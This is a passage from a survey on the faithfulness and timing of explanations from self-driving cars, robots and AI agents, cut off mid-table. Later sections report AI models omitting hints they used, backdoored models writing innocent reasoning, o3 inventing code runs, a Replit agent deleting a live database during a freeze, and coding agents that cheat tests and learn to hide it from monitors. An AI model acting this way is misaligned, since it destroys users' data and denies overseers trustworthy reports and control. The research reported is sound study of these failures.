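The researchers call their explanations causally faithful because the planner can act only on the concepts. Tomov says, "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it." Tomov contrasts these explanations with ones in natural language, which may be easy to understand but inaccurate.

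The cyclist episode contradicts that sentence, because a backup system that CW-Net doesn't cover made the car brake. The explanations showed that the driver's theory was wrong, but only follow-up analyses identified the backup system as the cause. The preprint mentions another episode, which the researchers left out, in which the trajectory generator was at fault. The generator runs before the concept layer, so if it proposes only bad trajectories, the concepts can explain why the car chose the least bad one but not why it had no better choice. The claim of faithfulness therefore covers only the step that rates the trajectories, not the whole car.

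Even within that step, a concept may not mean what its name suggests. The reward layer receives a score for "approaching stopped vehicle" rather than a yes or no, and small differences in the score can carry other information. Suppose the original planner slowed down at roadworks, and none of the concepts covers roadworks. During training, the new layers could learn to reproduce this behaviour by raising the stopped-vehicle score slightly wherever there are roadworks. The score would then cause the car to slow down, and changing it would change the car's speed, but the display would tell the driver about a stopped vehicle.

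Researchers who study concept-based models call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form of it, task leakage, with a measure of shared information:

*I*(*Ĉ*ᵢ; *Y*) > *I*(*C*ᵢ; *Y*)

Here *C*ᵢ is whether the concept is present, *Ĉ*ᵢ is the model's learned score for it, and *Y* is the output the model has to predict. The inequality means that the model's score reveals more about the output than the concept's actual presence does. In the example, the stopped-vehicle score helps predict where the planner slows down even when no vehicle has stopped. A concept's score can also leak information about other concepts. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes measures of both kinds of leakage.

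Leakage is tempting because it improves performance. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* notes that models can become much less accurate when they must rely on the concepts alone. CW-Net lost less than 1% of its driving performance, although its concepts had low precision in the preprint. The concepts may contain nearly everything the planner needs, or their scores may carry extra information, and we can't tell which from the driving results alone.

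Other models provide some evidence that the problem is common. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) examined models that identify birds in photographs from concepts such as wing colour. It tested whether the displayed concept scores were enough to reconstruct the models' predictions. In one test, a standard concept model did 3.61 percentage points better than the reconstruction, although differences in training may account for part of this gap, according to the paper.

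Low precision and leakage have different consequences for a user. In the cone episode, there was no stopped vehicle, but if the planner stopped because its stopped-vehicle score was high, the display correctly reported the planner's mistake, which is what an engineer wants to know. With leakage, the engineer would look for a fault in vehicle detection when something else had triggered the stop. To tell which has happened, the engineer would have to collect many scenes with a high score and see what they have in common.

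### Explaining by traffic rules

A concept such as "close to cyclist" describes the scene, but the user has to work out why it matters. Ye, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Explain While Planning*, use rules instead of concepts. Their planner is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it into a trajectory. They trained it to follow six rules: avoid collisions, stay in the lane, keep to the speed limit, respect the car's physical limits, drive smoothly and make progress. They wrote a formula for each rule that gives the penalty for breaking it.

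The explanation consists of a "pressure" for each rule. The software calculates how much that rule's cost would change if the trajectory changed slightly:

pressure of rule *i* = log(1 + *g*ᵢ / *κ*ᵢ)

Here *g*ᵢ is the average size of the cost's slope with respect to the points on the trajectory, and *κ*ᵢ puts the rules on a common scale. Computing the pressures exactly raised the time per planning step from 251 to 465 milliseconds. Ye and colleagues therefore trained a small additional network to estimate them from the planner's internal values, which added no measurable delay.

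The additional network runs alongside the planner and doesn't alter the trajectory, so the car would drive the same way even if every explanation were wrong. In simulations, the strongest rule was the same under the estimated and exact pressures in about 71% of cases, so a display of the strongest rule would have been wrong more than a quarter of the time. Pressures also tended to rise before the matching risk did, but the correlation was weak, averaging about 0.2. For collisions, it was 0.16 in the set that the researchers analysed in most detail.

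Even an exact pressure may not be what a passenger wants to know. While the car comfortably obeys a rule, that rule's penalty and the penalty's slope are both close to zero. If the planned path already stops well short of the ball, the collision rule therefore has a low pressure. The rule about making progress may well have the highest pressure, because the car is standing still. A passenger who asked why the car had stopped would then hear about the only rule that counted against stopping.

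On the researchers' hardest set of scenes, training with the rules raised the collision score from 87 to 92 out of 100 and lowered the progress score from 93 to 90. Rules can therefore improve the driving, regardless of how good the explanations are. Ye and colleagues didn't test the explanations on people or in a real car, and they left checking them by intervening in the planner to future work. CW-Net's concept scores are easier to check this way, since an engineer can change one and see whether the planner picks a different trajectory.

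## Do explanations written by language models reflect what drives the action?

Unlike CW-Net, which can only name concepts that its designers chose in advance, a language model can describe anything in view. A car could therefore tell its passenger, "I'm slowing down because a child may follow that ball." Depending on how the system produces this explanation, it may have nothing to do with why the car braked.

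Systems that put their actions into words use one of three arrangements. Let *x* be what the system has sensed, *a* its action and *c* the text:

- **Narrator:** *a* comes from *x*, then a separate model writes *c* from *x* and *a*
- **Joint output:** one model produces *a* from *x* and *c* from *x*
- **Reasoning first:** the model writes *c* from *x*, then produces *a* from *x* and *c*

A narrator model has no access to the decision it describes, so its explanation is about as informative as an observant passenger's comment. A model that produces the text and the action jointly computes both from the same internal values. If it misreads a traffic light, the mistake may appear in both, but the action doesn't depend on the text. When a model writes its reasoning before choosing an action, the text can influence that choice. The user still can't infer that it did, because the model also has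 the original input and may ignore what it wrote.

### From route logs to commentary

Early systems could describe a robot's actions without a language model. In *Verbalization*, Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso (2016) had a wheeled robot called CoBot describe the routes it drove through a university building. The software filled in sentences using the robot's map and route, and users could choose how detailed and technical the description was. The descriptions were as accurate as the robot's data, but they covered the route more than the reasons for it.

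In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) trained a network to write reasons for a car's actions. The training sentences came from people who had watched dashcam videos and written down what the driver did and why, so the reasons were onlookers' guesses. To tie the text to the driving network, the researchers trained one version to give the most weight to the same parts of the image as that network did, but this version has the same limitation as a heat map.

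Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2018) deliberately did not require explanations to reflect how a program chose its moves. For *Rationalization*, they recorded people thinking aloud while playing the video game Frogger, then trained a network to turn a program's moves into similar remarks. They wanted explanations that a human player might have given.

In 2023, the British self-driving company Wayve presented LINGO-1, a model trained on commentary that drivers spoke while driving. It could answer questions about a road scene but didn't steer the car. Its successor, LINGO-2, produces both a trajectory and a live commentary.

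### Alpamayo writes before it steers

Nvidia's Alpamayo models reason first. They are vision-language-action models, neural networks that take in images and text and put out actions, often with text. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes how they work:

1. A vision-language model processes the camera images and the car's recent motion.
2. It writes a short text that links a driving decision to its causes, for example that the car should move left because a stopped truck blocks the right side.
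3. A second network, the action expert, starts from random values for acceleration and steering and refines them in several steps into a path for the next six seconds or so.

Each refinement has the form

new *a* = *a* + *δ* · *v*(*a*, *o*, text)

where *δ* is the step size, *v* is the correction that the action expert computes, and *o* stands for the images and the car's motion. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) confirms that the action expert has access to the first network's stored values for all three inputs. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) takes it for granted that the trajectory correctly reflects the reasoning, but nothing in the design guarantees this.

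Alpamayo learns its reasoning from about 700,000 labelled video segments of human driving. For sudden manoeuvres, the labelling starts about half a second before the driver reacts. The labeller, usually another AI model, lists what mattered in the preceding two seconds, uses the next six seconds to identify the driver's decision, and writes a sentence connecting the two. Drawing the causes only from the earlier footage stops labellers from citing events that hadn't happened yet. However, the sentence is still an outsider's inference about why a human driver acted, and Alpamayo learns to write similar sentences alongside the trajectories it produces.

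Nvidia then used reinforcement learning to improve both. One reward came from another AI model, which graded the reasoning from 0 to 5 against the labelled text. A second was 1 if the manoeuvre in the text matched the trajectory and 0 otherwise. The results are for a small version of the model:

| Training | Grade for reasoning | Match between text and trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 |
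| Plus reward for reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 |
| Plus rewards for reasoning and matching | 4.5 | 0.85 |
| Plus rewards for reasoning, matching and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 |

Rewarding only good reasoning made the explanations look better but describe the driving less accurately. A reward for matching the explanation to the driving fixed this, but it compares only the manoeuvres. If the text says the car stopped for a red light when it stopped for a pedestrian, the model still receives the full matching reward.

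Writing the text also takes time. On a workstation graphics card, Alpamayo-R1 took 99 milliseconds per decision, including 70 to write about 40 tokens (words or parts of words), while a version without text took 29. But training with the text reduced how often the car left the road in 75 difficult simulated scenarios, from 17% of runs to 11%. This improvement doesn't show that the text explains the car's decisions well, since learning to write reasons may have taught the network more about traffic in general.

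NVIDIA's Alpamayo model family has grown quickly. In August 2026, 钛媒体 (TMTPost) reported that NVIDIA had opened Alpamayo 2 Super, whose outputs include reasoning text, to commercial use. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) deals with fitting such models onto a car's computer, and in December NVIDIA (2026) extended Alpamayo to robot navigation. The experiments below used earlier versions.

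Another way to reason before acting is to divide the work between two models. In *NaviDriveVLM* (Tao, Taghavi and colleagues, 2026), a large model writes a scene description, a recommended action and a reason. A smaller model uses this text and the images to plan the path. The text improved planning in the researchers' tests. But the large model also received a command such as "Keep Straight" or "Decelerate Stop", which the researchers had derived from the path the car actually took. The model therefore had information about the right answer before it wrote a reason.

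### GridDriver writes after it has planned

*GridDriver* (Winter, Engel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can write its explanation either before or after the plan. It converts images from six cameras into an overhead map of the surroundings, from which a small language model predicts the car's path for the next three seconds. The system also selects from 18 icons, such as those for yielding or following another vehicle.

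The model was trained on sentences generated by fixed rules from labelled objects, maps and the car's motion. A reviewer checked these sentences against the camera images for 200 scenes and found about 90% fully correct. The model's own sentences were fully correct in 80% of the same scenes, and their main statement was correct in 87%. These figures measure how well the sentences match the scene, not whether they identify what influenced the car's plan, which is harder to check.

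On the researchers' test vehicle, GridDriver wrote each explanation after making the plan it described, so the explanation can't have influenced the plan. The system computed a path in about 33 milliseconds and completed a sentence after 153 milliseconds on average, spreading the writing over several camera frames so that it didn't delay the next plan. The display shows each sentence for at least two seconds, while the system makes 9.4 new plans a second, so a passenger may be reading about a plan that the system has since replaced 18 times.

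GridDriver didn't steer the vehicle during these tests. In one recorded scene, it attributed the vehicle's slowing near a dead end to another moving vehicle, although all the cars nearby were parked. Winter and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to describe actions from their surroundings without identifying their causes.

### Changing the text to see whether the path changes

Researchers can test a model that writes its reasoning before planning a path by replacing that reasoning with a false reason, keeping the images the same and computing the path again. If the path doesn't change, the original reasoning probably didn't influence it.

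Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this with four models. Because a model may react to any change of wording, they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

effect of an edit = shift in the path after the edit − shift in the path after the paraphrase

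For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the camera images. The table gives average shifts along the path:

| Model | Text removed | Stated decision changed | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m |
| ORION | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 2.41 m |

(The ORION figures come from a different set of scenes.)

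Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than inserting a false decision did. For ORION, changing the decision had no more effect than paraphrasing the text. Alpamayo 1.5 apparently doesn't need its reasoning to plan a path, since it planned almost the same one without any text. But a false decision still moved its path about a fifth as much as blanking the cameras did.

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests in a driving simulator. They took a text that made ORION slow down and inserted it throughout a drive, which shortened the predicted path by 0.437 metres on average. Shuffling the words into nonsense shortened it by 0.429 metres, and repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it by 0.846 metres, almost twice as much. ORION's text can evidently influence how it drives, but not through what the text means.

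Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of inserted text. On an empty road, false text about a car ahead made it travel 20.1 metres less in 5.9 seconds. The researchers then placed real obstacles in the simulation and inserted the false statement that the road was clear. Without this statement, the car had stopped for every obstacle. With it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, but it always stopped for a stationary car.

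Nguyen and colleagues call the link between text and action in Alpamayo 1.5 strong, while Manalu and colleagues call it weak. They differ partly because Manalu and colleagues compared the text's effect with that of blinding the cameras, which few changes could match. Manalu and colleagues also used real recordings of the kind Alpamayo is designed for, while Nguyen and colleagues used a simulator. The simulator's images were unfamiliar to the model, which probably made it rely more on the text, so Nguyen and colleagues treat their effect sizes as upper limits.

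Winter and colleagues tested GridDriver with the text written before the plan. A pedestrian warning shortened the three-second path by 0.49 metres when no pedestrian was there and by 0.46 metres when one was. For a stationary car, text stating that the road was free lengthened the path by 0.64 metres if the road was free and by 0.55 metres if it was blocked. The text therefore influenced the plan, but whether it was true made little difference. These results don't apply to the sentences the passengers saw, which were written after the plan.

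### Whether the car does what the text describes

A text can match the action without causing it. In the simulator, ORION's text and speed agreed in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the scene, because both responded to the same images. Alpamayo 1.5's text and speed agreed less often, partly because the model had braked early and was barely moving while its text still called for braking. If Nguyen and colleagues had checked only for agreement, they would have wrongly ranked ORION above Alpamayo 1.5.

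For steering, Manalu and colleagues compared the side named in the text with the side where the path ended. AutoVLA's path matched in 187 of 202 cases on one set of scenes. Alpamayo 1.5 matched in only 71 of 155 and Alpamayo-R1 in 59 of 121, about what chance would give. Nvidia released Alpamayo-R1 without the reinforcement learning that had raised its matching score, but Alpamayo 1.5 had such training.

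This test may be too strict for small manoeuvres, because a car that moves slightly left within its lane on a right-hand bend still ends up further to the right. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) avoided this problem by having people judge 150 pairs of texts and trajectories from Alpamayo 1.5. The judges first assessed whether each text was reliable, meaning that it fitted the scene, proposed something safe and made sense. A third of the texts failed, mostly because they described something the camera images didn't support, such as a vehicle "ahead" that was in the next lane. The trajectory followed 74 of the 100 reliable texts. A user could therefore have relied on both the reason and the stated manoeuvre in about half of all cases (74 of 150).

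The text was reliable in 61 of 75 cases of lane keeping, but in only 16 of 42 lane changes and 3 of 8 cases of yielding. Yu and colleagues chose scenes for variety, so these rates don't describe an average drive. But they suggest that the text is least reliable when a safety driver would most want to know what the car is about to do.

Manalu and colleagues also removed objects from the images. The new text never mentioned the removed object, so the text depends on what the cameras show. But the new path didn't always match the new text.

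A model may detect every object in a scene without identifying which ones matter. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car passing a green light, with a pedestrian waiting at the kerb and a parked car to the right. The light is the reason the car proceeds, the pedestrian would matter only after stepping out, and the parked car is irrelevant. The study tested 13 models on more than 7,000 questions of this kind. The best model was right 70.6% of the time, and four did worse than guessing. Models that answered more accurately did not predict better paths when the scene was altered.

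### What reasoning models leave out

Studies of chatbots have found the same gap outside driving. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Such omissions are hard to spot because the rest of the reasoning can look complete.

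In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful explanations without planting hints. They asked models both whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models answered yes to both or no to both and wrote a different justification each time. The rate of such contradictions was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. These results are compatible with those from experiments that planted hints, since a model can answer consistently and still not mention a hint.

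A model can also easily use a hint without writing anything down. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that reasoning text is more revealing when the task is too hard to do without it. Driving seems to be a task where the text is less revealing, at least for Alpamayo 1.5, which planned nearly the same path with its text removed.

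These results are all from 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. More recent work on driving doesn't suggest that the problem goes away as models improve. Yu and colleagues cite a study by Foutter and colleagues, in which human judges found that reinforcement learning often improved Alpamayo's trajectories while its reasoning stayed the same or got worse. They also cite work by Severi and colleagues on models secretly trained to misbehave in response to a trigger. Such models can act on the trigger while writing harmless-looking reasoning.

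### Agents that browse, buy and write code

Software agents give users several kinds of text. Before a task, a coding agent may present a plan for approval. During the task, it shows the commands it runs and the file changes it makes, often with a running commentary. Browsing agents show the page they are on and usually ask before paying for something. Both kinds of agent write a report at the end.

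The commands and file changes are the most dependable part of what users see, because ordinary software records them. The reasoning is less direct than it looks. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in 2024, it hid the full reasoning the model produced before answering and showed users a summary written by a model, which can leave out things that the reasoning contained.

Tests of what agents tell users cover only part of this question. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that the company's browsing agent asked for confirmation in 92% of the test cases in which it should have. This figure does not measure whether the agent described a purchase correctly when it asked.

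Language models can falsely report having completed work. Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Transluce, questioned an early version of OpenAI's o3 that had no tools for running code. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* describes how the model often claimed to have run code anyway, in one case on a laptop, and made up further details when challenged. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. The agent said it had panicked. A log of its commands could show the deletion but couldn't confirm that explanation. The agent also wrote that the data couldn't be restored, but Lemkin restored it.

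Written reasoning can nevertheless expose what an agent is doing. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues studied coding agents that cheated, for example by making tests pass without solving the problem. A second model caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the agent's reasoning, and 60% when it saw only the actions. When the researchers penalised the agent for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it. As with Alpamayo's reasoning reward, training the agent to write reasoning that looked good made that reasoning less informative.

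### A record or an explanation?

The best argument for keeping the text is that it can help detect unsafe actions even if it didn't cause them. In Yu and colleagues' sample, 27% of the trajectories that contradicted a reliable text were unsafe, compared with 3% of those that followed it. Software could compare the text with the trajectory during a drive and alert a safety driver when they disagree. Yu and colleagues built such a monitor, which caught most of the unsafe contradictions but also raised many false alarms. It can't catch an unsafe trajectory that matches the text. An engineer can also use the text to find recordings worth examining, such as every stop that the car attributed to a vehicle that people can't see.

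To treat the text as an explanation, the engineer would need evidence that the stated reason affected what the car did on that occasion. For Alpamayo, the engineer can get this evidence by replaying the scene with the stated reason changed. This doesn't work for a narrator or for the sentences GridDriver generates on the road, because that text comes too late to affect the action. For those systems, the engineer has to change the scene instead, for example by removing the pedestrian from the images and checking whether the car still slows down.

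Designers could make the explanations more faithful by making the action depend more on the text. But Nguyen and colleagues point out that a model that acts on its reasoning also acts on the mistakes in it. Alpamayo 1.5, for example, ran over a pedestrian because it followed its text. The meaning of ORION's text didn't affect its actions, so a false reason couldn't steer it, but its reasons didn't explain what it did either.

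## When should a system explain, and through what display?

An accurate explanation can still be harmful or useless if it comes at the wrong moment. A safety driver reading why the car chose its lane isn't watching the road, and a passenger who learns about a detour after the car has parked can no longer do anything about it.

### The cost of speaking

A simple formula for the value of interrupting the user with a message at time *t* is

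value(*t*) = *u* × *b*(*t*) − *c*(*t*)

where *u* is the probability that the user doesn't already know what the message would tell them, *b*(*t*) is the benefit of knowing it at that time, and *c*(*t*) is the cost of the interruption. Silence has a value of zero. The system picks the time with the highest value, or stays silent if no value is above zero.

The figures in this example are invented. Each message has a benefit of 10 points if the passenger hears it at once.

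| Situation | Speak now | Speak in 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| The car gives way to a pedestrian, and the passenger is watching the road | 0.2 × 10 − 3 = −1 | 0.2 × 1 − 3 = −2.8 |
| The car can't reach the drop-off point, and the passenger's film is about to end | 0.9 × 10 − 6 = +3 | 0.9 × 9 − 2 = +6.1 |
| The car is about to pull over for an ambulance, and the passenger is on the phone | 0.9 × 10 − 3 = +6 | 0.9 × 2 − 3 = −1.2 |

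The car would say nothing about the pedestrian, mention the drop-off point after the film and announce the ambulance immediately.

The result depends heavily on *u*, which the system can only estimate. The value of 0.2 assumes that the passenger only needs to know about the pedestrian. If the passenger also wonders whether the car has noticed the pedestrian, *u* might be 0.5, and speaking now would be worth 0.5 × 10 − 3 = +2.

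### Speaking now, later or not at all

*When2Talk* compares these three choices in a virtual-reality experiment. Forty-one people aged 19 to 30 rode in the passenger seat of a self-driving car. On some rides, the car announced every event at once. On others, it followed a selective rule and sometimes waited 20 seconds or said nothing. The researchers fixed the choice for each event in advance, so no software had to estimate what the passenger knew.

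Participants rated each event on scales from 1 to 7. In each pair of ratings, the first is for the car that always spoke and the second for the selective car:

| Event | Passenger's activity | Selective car | Interruption | Usefulness | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | Silent | 3.7 → 1.5 | 4.7 → 2.4 | 4.7 → 4.5 |
| Roadworks | Watching the road | Silent | 3.9 → 1.6 | 3.9 → 2.5 | 4.4 → 4.6 |
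| Emergency vehicle | Phone task with breaks | Spoke at once | 1.9 → 2.5 | 5.9 → 5.9 | 6.1 → 6.1 |
| Later arrival time | Phone task with breaks | Waited | 4.0 → 2.6 | 4.0 → 4.2 | 4.2 → 5.2 |
| Blocked drop-off point | Watching a video | Waited | 4.3 → 2.5 | 5.1 → 4.8 | 4.1 → 5.0 |
| Slight slowdown | Watching a video | Silent | 4.4 → 2.2 | 3.6 → 2.4 | 3.7 → 5.2 |

Waiting made the messages less disruptive and did not detectably reduce their usefulness. Silence also reduced interruption, but participants always found it less useful than a message. Average trust was almost the same for both cars.

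For the emergency vehicle, both cars gave the same message at the same time, yet their interruption ratings differed by about half a point, which gives a rough idea of how noisy the ratings are. Waiting or staying silent reduced the ratings by much more, 1.5 to 2.3 points.

Participants didn't rate silence as significantly more appropriate than a message, even though they could see the pedestrian and the roadworks for themselves. One participant wanted to hear about events because a message "confirms that the car noticed the event too". A short acknowledgement such as "Pedestrian ahead" might provide that confirmation, and any details could follow later.

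### What the message should contain

Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, tested the wording of messages on 64 students in a driving simulator. The students drove the car themselves, but it braked automatically for hazards such as debris or a jaywalker. Just before it braked, three of the four groups heard a message:

- **"How":** "Car is braking"
- **"Why":** "Obstacle ahead"
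- **Both:** "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead"

Students who heard only that the car was braking ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who also heard "Obstacle ahead." Hearing only "Obstacle ahead" made no difference compared with silence. Students felt best about "Obstacle ahead" alone and worst about the combined message, although those who heard the combined message drove most safely.

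Koo and colleagues suggest that the message "Car is braking" made drivers leave too much to the car. But running over the edge of the road was the only one of six driving measures that differed significantly between the groups. If the messages had no effect, each measure would still have a 1% chance of producing a result this strong, and at least one of six independent measures would do so about 6% of the time.

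Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023), in *What and When to Explain?*, tested visual explanations in cars on real roads, using mixed reality to add graphics to the scene. The graphics showed what the car had detected, what it was paying attention to, or both, and appeared either all the time or only in risky situations. Showing what the car had detected improved passengers' trust, sense of safety and awareness of the situation without adding to their mental load, even when the display gave no causes. Limiting explanations to risky moments was most promising for passengers who felt overwhelmed.

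*Human-centric Intelligibility for Automated Vehicles* (Kim and Kim, 2025), a later paper from the same group, concludes that passengers need to know what the car is doing more than why. This differs from the students' preference for "why" messages partly because the studies label messages differently. The "why" message "Obstacle ahead" tells the driver what the car has detected, much as the successful graphics did. Neither experiment tested a fuller reason, such as "a child may follow that ball".

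### Before or after the manoeuvre

In *Look Who's Talking Now*, Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) put 32 people in a simulated, fully self-driving car. Each person took four drives of six to eight minutes, with three unexpected events per drive. The car explained its actions seven seconds beforehand, within a second afterwards, or not at all. On the fourth drive, it explained its planned action and then asked for permission.

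People trusted the car most when it explained itself beforehand. On average, they trusted it no more in the two drives where it explained itself without asking permission than in the drive without explanations, so the benefit came from the timing. Trust scores were also no higher when the car asked permission than when it gave no explanation, and people found it less intelligent when it asked than when it explained beforehand. But when they ranked the four drives by trust, they placed the car that asked about as high as the one that explained beforehand. Anxiety and mental workload did not differ significantly between the drives.

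The drives also involved different events. The car that explained afterwards had to avoid a truck that had stopped abruptly, while the car that explained beforehand slowed down for an oversized vehicle. Some of the difference in trust may therefore come from what happened on the road.

A car can't always give seven seconds' notice. At 50 km/h, it travels 97 metres in that time. It can announce a detour that early, but not braking for a ball that has just rolled out from behind a truck. After a sudden event, an explanation may still help the user's mental model. Du and colleagues describe an earlier study in which drivers felt they understood the system better when it explained a takeover request after making it, although their trust didn't rise significantly.

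People most want explanations in emergencies, when there is little time to give them. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *To Explain or Not to Explain*, collected ratings of how much an explanation was needed in 1,103 driving clips. According to a short review, *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024), the ratings were highest for near-crashes and emergencies. Zadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *X-Blocks*, recommend naming only the most important cause when time is short.

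### Letting a language model decide

A designer can't list every event in advance, as the *When2Talk* researchers did. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, a language model decides during the ride whether a simulated taxi should explain itself. At each step, it receives:

- the passenger's last confirmed request, which is to drive faster, drive more carefully or stop
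- the car's current action, which is one of seven changes in speed
- a short description of the surroundings, including the car in front, the next traffic light and the next crossing, but nothing more than 50 metres away

The model must answer either "explain" or "no explanation needed". It should choose "explain" only for clear safety-related conflicts or delays, and "no explanation needed" when the car's behaviour is ordinary, helps to fulfil the passenger's request or has no bearing on it. For example, a passenger who has asked for a careful ride hears no explanation when the car brakes gently. If the answer is "explain", another call to the language model produces one or two reassuring sentences about the most safety-relevant thing nearby.

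The system interpreted 32 of 33 requests correctly. The one error was potentially serious, because the system took a request to stop as a request for a comfortable ride. The researchers judged when the system spoke and what it said only from examples of simulated drives, without a user study. In these examples, the system explained why the car slowed down against the passenger's wishes for a red light or a pedestrian, but it also explained some small speed changes, where the explanations added little.

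The model can also give a wrong reason. In one example, the taxi told its passenger that it was accelerating "to smoothly merge with traffic ahead", but there was nowhere to merge because the simulated road had one lane in each direction and the taxi couldn't change lanes.

The rule for silence also has gaps. It covers only the current action, so a system following it can't give the advance notice that raised trust in the experiment by Du and colleagues. The system also compares that action with the passenger's request instead of with what the passenger expects. A passenger who has asked for a careful ride might hear nothing during a ten-minute wait behind a stationary car, because standing still doesn't conflict with the request.

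### Choosing a display

**Speech** reaches people who are looking elsewhere. Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2024) note in *TimelyTale* that speech may work better than graphics for a passenger whose eyes are busy, because it doesn't compete for visual attention. But it interrupts conversations, and a passenger who misses a word can't reread it.

**Text** stays available for a second look, but the user has to read it. It can also go out of date. GridDriver's sentences, for example, stay on the screen while the car replaces its plan many times.

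Percentages on a dashboard can show how sure the system is. Du and colleagues cite two studies in which information about a car's uncertainty improved drivers' awareness of the situation and their knowledge of the car's limitations. But a safety driver can't tell from "cyclist 60%" whether to take the wheel. The number is also only as reliable as the classifier that produces it, and this was a weakness of the concepts on CW-Net's display.

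**A map with the planned path** shows a manoeuvre before it happens. If the line bends around a parked van, a passenger can see at a glance what the car will do and probably why. The map is less helpful when the car stops for no visible reason, because a line that ends in front of the car doesn't show what is blocking the way.

**Augmented reality** places graphics over the user's view of the road, so the user doesn't have to match objects on a screen to objects outside. This worked well for the passengers in the on-road study by Kim and Yeo's team, but the graphics can draw a driver's attention away from the road. In *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS* (2025), an on-road study of displays projected into the driver's view, 80% of participants said they wouldn't consider such a display safe to use while driving.

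**Lights** take the least effort to notice. An indicator on the hospital robot could warn the nurse that the robot is about to turn, but not that a bed is blocking the corridor. People have to learn a code to understand more complicated light signals.

Combining displays can give users more information than they can handle. Wang's *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving* tested 39 people in a simulator and found that drivers preferred more information, but that it might slow their response to hazards.

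### Motion that shows intent

A robot can also communicate through the way it moves, which takes no extra reading or listening. Researchers distinguish three qualities:

- **Predictable** motion is what an observer who knows the goal would expect.
- **Legible** motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal work it out early.
- **Explicable** motion fits the observer's beliefs about the robot, even if those beliefs are wrong and another motion would suit the robot better.

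Anca Dragan and colleagues distinguished predictable from legible motion in 2013. They assumed that observers expect a robot to move efficiently, and so judge how likely each possible goal is by how well the movement so far fits an efficient route to it.

Suppose a robot arm is reaching for one of two cups on a table. Both cups are 40 cm in front of the hand, one 10 cm to the left and the other 10 cm to the right. The robot wants the right cup. If the observer considers both cups equally likely at first, a simple version of the calculation is

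*P*(right cup) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*d*_L − *d*_R)/2))

where *d*_L and *d*_R are the distances in centimetres from the hand to the left and right cups. The number 2 is an assumption about how strictly the observer expects efficient motion. The table compares three movements when the hand has moved 10 cm forward:

| Movement | Sideways position | *d*_L | *d*_R | *P*(right cup) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the right cup | 2.5 cm right | 32.5 cm | 30.9 cm | 69% |
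| Out to the right, then forward | 10 cm right | 36.1 cm | 30.0 cm | 95% |
| Out to the left, then across | 5 cm left | 30.4 cm | 33.5 cm | 17% |

The straight movement is the predictable one. The movement that starts to the right is more legible because it makes the goal almost certain after a quarter of the way. It is also longer, at 44.1 cm instead of 41.2 cm.

Now suppose the arm has a stiff joint, so the quickest way for it to reach the cup on the right is to swing left first. An observer who doesn't know about the joint would think it was going for the cup on the left. The explicable choice is to move straight to the cup on the right, even though this takes longer. The rescue robot in the study by Chakraborti and colleagues faced the same choice between an expected route and a better one.

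Legible motion suits a co-worker who needs to know which cup to leave alone. If the robot has already announced which cup it will take, the detour wastes time and may look odd. Motion also can't entirely replace words. Young, Lian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* that even legible motion can become ambiguous when an obstacle forces the robot off its expected path.

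### A guide robot for blind people

Blind users can feel a robot turn but can't see why. Young and colleagues built a guide from a four-legged robot with a rigid handle and a loudspeaker. A camera and detection software find obstacles and estimate their distance, and a planner supplies the path ahead. A language model turns this information into spoken messages of at most eight words, such as "Clear path ahead. Chair left 1.7m away."

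Twelve people each walked six times along an indoor route with three versions of the system. Two were blind or visually impaired, and ten were sighted and wore eye masks. They rated their satisfaction with the explanations from 1 to 5:

| Information used for the messages | New message | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
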